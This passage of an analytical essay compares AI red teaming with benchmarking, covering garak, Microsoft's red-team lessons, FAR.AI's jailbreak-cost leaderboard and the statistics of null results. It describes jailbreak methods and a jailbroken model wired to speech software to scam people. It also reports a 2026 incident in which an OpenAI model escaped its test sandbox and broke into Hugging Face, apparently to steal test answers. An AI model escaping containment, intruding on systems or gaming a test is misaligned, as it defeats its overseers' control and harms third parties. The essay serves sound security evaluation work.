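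Users who follow that advice run a fixed set of tests in the same way on each model, which amounts to a benchmark, though one that expires quickly. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's claim that treating garak results as a benchmark is pointless. The documentation is unsigned, so the change may not be Derczynski's own, although he heads the project. The newer position is better because it lets people compare models while the comparison is still current and includes advice to read the report as well.

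### The same distinction at Microsoft

Microsoft's AI red team drew the same distinction from its own work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists eight lessons from testing more than 100 products, and the third is "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking".

Bullwinkel and colleagues' main reason for separating red teaming from benchmarking concerns harms, whereas Derczynski and NVIDIA are mostly concerned with attacks, since there are always more prompts to try and published ones stop being informative. A new capability can cause a kind of harm that nobody has defined yet, and existing benchmarks measure only harms that people already recognise. In one operation, Bullwinkel's team jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software, creating a system that could talk to people and try to scam them automatically.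 Keeping a benchmark's prompts secret and updating them regularly would do much to keep them informative, but it wouldn't have led anyone to build and test that system.

Both groups also stress context. Microsoft gives the example of a model that poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Both groups cite Raji and colleagues on the limits of benchmarks, so their agreement isn't entirely independent. Microsoft's evidence is its own team's experience, and the paper doesn't test how many of the team's findings a benchmark would have caught.

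Microsoft gives measurement a larger role, though. Its partner teams run safety benchmarks, and the red team's findings can help in designing new ones. The red team itself sometimes needs to measure how often something happens. When it tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. The tutorial's principle that "If it happens once, it happens" applies to a leaked password, but not to bias. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary is weak evidence of bias, since an unbiased generator would sometimes produce one too.

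### The case for comparison

People who buy or regulate AI systems often have to compare them. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, describes the lack of any agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. A red team's list of findings is little help to someone choosing between two models, because a good red team will probably find problems in both.

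FAR.AI launched a leaderboard in July 2026 to try to fill this gap. It ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if it exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. Cost is a sensible measure, since Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of practical security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that governments could require FAR.AI's accompanying minimum standard in public procurement.

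Like NVIDIA, FAR.AI draws a firm conclusion only from a bad result. Its announcement describes a good result as "not a certificate of safety", while a bad one means that attackers can break the model with techniques that other developers already defend against. But the leaderboard is difficult to reconcile with the garak paper's statement that benchmarks are not a productive evaluation of a system's security, because it is useful for a buyer to know that one model costs $58 to break and another more than $14,000.

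The results also challenge the idea that finding weaknesses takes human skill. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random and expert attacks across five domains for each of the two models that broke, and found a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The expert found many more jailbreaks, but mostly where random search had already found weaknesses. But the expert had to use the same components as the random search and spread the attacks evenly over the main strategies, so the comparison didn't test whether a person could invent a new kind of attack.

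The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than as actual prices. People who checked 600 results by hand found that the automated scoring had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, and 33% in biology. The misses evidently aren't spread evenly. If they were, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold, yet ten expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed that threshold in biology. None did for Grok 4.5, which may be a real improvement, but the missed jailbreaks make this result weaker evidence of one.

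## What a red-team result can show about a model's safety

A single failure by the model shows that the failure is possible, as NVIDIA puts it, but a red team that finds no failures has proved very little, even with perfect scoring. An attack's success varies from one try to the next and with what the attacker asks for, as the tutorial *LLM Security* explains, so an attack that fails once may still work on another try or with a different request.

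### What finding nothing rules out

Suppose, in an example not taken from Derczynski's work, that an attack succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries. A tester who makes 500 independent tries has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never seeing it work. For a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the tester would need about 3,000 tries.

Testers don't know an attack's success rate in advance, but if they see no successes in 500 tries, they can calculate the highest rate that would still be plausible. With the usual cut-off of 5%, they solve (1 − p)^500 = 0.05, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. This all but rules out an attack that works one time in ten. But at a rate of 0.6%, attackers who made a million attempts would succeed about 6,000 times.

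The bound holds only for the attack, the request and the version of the model that the tester used. If the tester had split the 500 tries into ten for each of 50 requests, the upper bound for any one request would be about 26%. The tries also have to be independent. Repeating a prompt adds no evidence if the model's settings make it give the same answer every time.

The calculation doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a model ignored ten kinds of overt planted instruction every time, but leaked the same information up to 100% of the time when the researchers reworded the request. A long search by skilled people using many methods is better evidence than 500 repeats of one prompt, but nobody can turn its results into a percentage because there is no complete list of attacks to sample from.

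### What one failure leaves open

One successful attack shows that a model can fail, provided somebody judged the reply correctly. That may not tell the model's owner much. Sven Cattell, an organiser of DEF CON's AI Village, writes that generative models will always have exploitable vulnerabilities. If he is right, the owner should already expect that the model can fail, and the useful information is how it fails and how easily.

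DEF CON's organisers released the first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report on the conference's 2024 findings, in early February 2025, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). In it, Cattell says a report of a flaw should include "statistical proof" that the defences are too easy to break in a situation within the model's intended use. On this view, AI security should make breaks difficult and short-lived, because nobody can make them impossible.

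Cattell's principle conflicts with the tutorial's "If it happens once, it happens". A tester who succeeds once in 2,000 tries and another who succeeds once in two have both shown that a failure is possible, but the second finding is far more urgent. Derczynski's principle works well for deciding whether a weakness exists and deserves a closer look, but Cattell's is better for deciding what to fix first. Applying Cattell's requires measuring how often a failure occurs soon after discovering it.

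### Whether a model without a policy can fail

Both men think a tester needs to know what the model should do. In the garak paper, Derczynski and colleagues write that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They reason that attacks arise when instructions conflict, so an attack can take place only if the builder's intentions for the application are documented or otherwise explicitly known.

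The inference is too strong, because a conflict requires that the builder intended something, not that anyone wrote it down. If a bank's chatbot tells one customer another customer's balance, it has failed, even if the bank never thought to forbid this.

NVIDIA's 2025 definition handles the bank correctly because it allows the behaviour contract to be implicit. But it also describes the contract as "pre-specified", which is hard to reconcile with "implicit".

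In the *Almanack*, Cattell writes that public red teaming of an AI model "is not possible" because the documentation of what models should do is fragmented, and most model cards don't supply what is missing. He would start with the uses and restrictions people want for a model, then test it.

Derczynski and colleagues also allow a scan to come before a policy, since they expect a garak scan to help an organisation write its policies. This seems circular given their claim about failure modes, because a scan of a model with no policy could not, by definition, find a failure. The simplest solution is to treat the scan's hits as candidate failures. A scan might show that a model will write phishing emails, and its owner can then decide whether to forbid them. If the owner does, the same behaviour counts as a failure from then on. This reading fits the paper's frequent use of "potential vulnerabilities",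 and it makes a scan useful to an owner who hasn't written a policy yet.

How much a written policy matters also depends on the harm. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) separate "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, which people define and rank differently, from "consentive" risks, such as leaked private data, which people agree are unacceptable in any context. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. So in most of this research, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure before a result means much. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum. They count vulnerable code as consentive, for example, but a teacher of secure programming might reasonably ask for some.

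The *Almanack*'s AI chapter, "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", is less hostile to Derczynski's position than its title suggests. Cattell draws nearly the same distinction as Derczynski between evaluations, which probe for known problems, and red teaming, which looks for unknown ones. Cattell complains that policymakers who demand red teaming usually get evaluations. The *Almanack*'s summary adds that "a collection of great hacks" hasn't made systems secure, and calls for developers to design security in from the start.

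Cattell's remedy is a disclosure programme for AI models that also accepts reports of flaws in the evaluations. The AI Village tried a version of this in 2024. Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in bounties. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event. Cattell judged the participants' security evaluations better than the existing ones. He was assessing an event he helped organise, but his assessment suggests that people who find new failures can also build good tests for them.

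### The model and the system around it

Most people use a language model through a system, such as ChatGPT, that adds filters, stored instructions and connections to other software. These extra layers make red-team results hard to reproduce and introduce weaknesses of their own. OpenAI responds to some weaknesses within days by changing the software around the model, so an attack can stop working even though the model hasn't changed. The tutorial's presenters treat an open-weight model, downloaded and run with standard software, as close enough to the model alone.

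If an assistant writes database commands, a test of the model checks whether a trick prompt can get it to write a command that deletes customer records. A test of the system also checks whether the assistant's account has permission to delete anything. Without that permission, the records are safe even if the model writes the command. Conversely, the model may refuse every trick prompt while the system saves its chat logs where any employee can read them.

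garak can send prompts to a complete application, and even to a chatbot that contains no language model. But it looks for failures in the replies. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it did not deal with problems in the wider system, such as code execution or insufficient access controls, and they recommended pairing it with other security tools. At that time its probes were also only in English. This limits what a clean scan from that period can show, because translating a request into a less widely used language is one of the attacks in the tutorial.

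People who discuss red teaming often don't say which kind of test they mean. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that most of CSET's conversations assumed red teaming meant prompting a language model, and implicitly put attacks on the model itself and the software around it in a different category. A buyer who hears that a vendor has red-teamed a product should therefore ask whether anyone tested the product's permissions.

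### From a finding to a release decision

NVIDIA has to use results like these to decide whether to release a model. In its 2025 post, the company says that human red teaming informs this decision, builds up a pool of skilled people, and gives the company "the confidence that we're making the best effort and getting good results" with its AI security.

The part about effort is reasonable, because a company can know how hard it has looked. "Good results" is harder to justify. If the red team found failures and the developers fixed them, that is a good result in the ordinary sense, but the team can confirm a fix only by attacking again and finding nothing, and that second search has the same limits as the first. If the phrase means the red team found few failures, it conflicts with the post's argument that red teaming doesn't quantify security. The post also doesn't explain what "expectations"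 a model has to meet before release, so a reader can't judge how demanding they are.

Feffer and colleagues searched reports and news stories for red-teaming exercises and found six with enough public detail to study. These covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the various models at a public DEF CON event. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

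Red teaming may still have stopped releases that a search of public reports would probably miss, since a company that shelves a model after testing has little reason to publicise it. The search result is also consistent with NVIDIA's description of postponing a model until its developers have improved it. Still, Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team that would recommend it often has no power to make it happen. The concern about internal teams applies to NVIDIA's two as much as to anyone's.

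Their evidence supports Derczynski on the value of discovery, since in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the searches were uneven, because crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. If a type of harm has no recorded failures, it may be that nobody seriously tested for it.

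Feffer and colleagues are more critical of the reporting. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. It was often hard to tell whether the developers had dealt adequately with the risks the testers found. Comments that companies and others sent to NIST, the US standards agency, were consistent with this, and even firms with red-teaming experience asked for concrete guidance.

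Security theatre means measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues use the term for presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk, not for red teaming itself, and they accept that companies may red-team effectively in private. The criticism would apply to NVIDIA only if it offered having red-teamed a model as reassurance in itself. Publishing findings in Model Card++ partly answers the criticism, depending on how much detail the company includes.

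Feffer and colleagues also list questions for red teams to answer before, during and after an exercise. One is what level of risk is acceptable for the vulnerability under test. Answering it beforehand would make a result of zero successful attacks much easier to use. If an owner decides that one success in 1,000 tries is too many, 500 tries without a success are not enough, but about 3,000 would be. This works for a known attack, but no number of tries can show that the risk from an attack nobody has thought of is acceptable.

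### Containment and the Hugging Face break-in

If testing can't rule out failure, the owner of a system has to limit the damage a failure can do. Those limits failed in July 2026, according to the software developer Willison (2026), while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on an unreleased model with its guardrails turned off. The model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

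Willison wrote that the model wanted to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that its own AI-assisted monitoring first detected the intrusion.

One such escape proves that this sandbox could fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how a released model would behave with its guardrails on. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted on 22 July, thought an open-weight model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks with the right tools. In his view, the incident was surprising only to people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Ptacek was giving an opinion rather than reporting a test result, but if he is right, testing the model's abilities could not have replaced testing the sandbox.

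In posts on Bluesky, Derczynski quoted Hugging Face's disclosure of the incident. He thought it worth sharing, but he may not agree with it. In October 2026 he posted about another defence problem, how to separate instructions from data. Both subjects concern limiting what an attacker can achieve, which suggests that he cares about more than finding new attacks, although two posts are weak evidence of his priorities.

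Derczynski's colleagues Lynch and Harang (2025) had argued for containment a year earlier in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They warned that attackers can potentially control the model that drives an agent, and advised developers to "be very careful about what tools your agent can access". Derczynski was not a co-author of the talk, but the slides list him as a member of NVIDIA's AI Red Team.

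Separating instructions from data would address the cause of the problem more directly. Conventional computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which attackers once routinely exploited to make a machine run data as code. Operating systems now prevent code from running in some areas of memory. A language model has no equivalent barrier, because its instructions and the documents it reads arrive as one stream of text.

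Three papers from 2026 give little reason to expect such a barrier soon. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes existing defences against prompt injection as attempts to build one that fall short of a robust boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* presents a theorem that models cannot fully separate the two if they represent them in the same way. It proposes several layers of defence now and different model designs later, and notes that comparable defences for conventional computers took about three decades to mature.

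Until then, safety has to depend mostly on controls outside the model. These are also easier to test, because a tester can check every permission on an agent's account but can't try every prompt an attacker might write. Permissions don't prevent every failure, since an agent may misuse access it needs, and a flaw in the sandbox can give it access nobody granted.

In September 2026 NVIDIA, Derczynski's employer, announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Kobie (2026), in *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, reported as a way to rein in rogue agents. The product gives NVIDIA a commercial interest in the case for containment, although Lynch and Harang were making that case before the break-in. Only people trying to break out of the platform could begin to establish whether it would have stopped OpenAI's agents.
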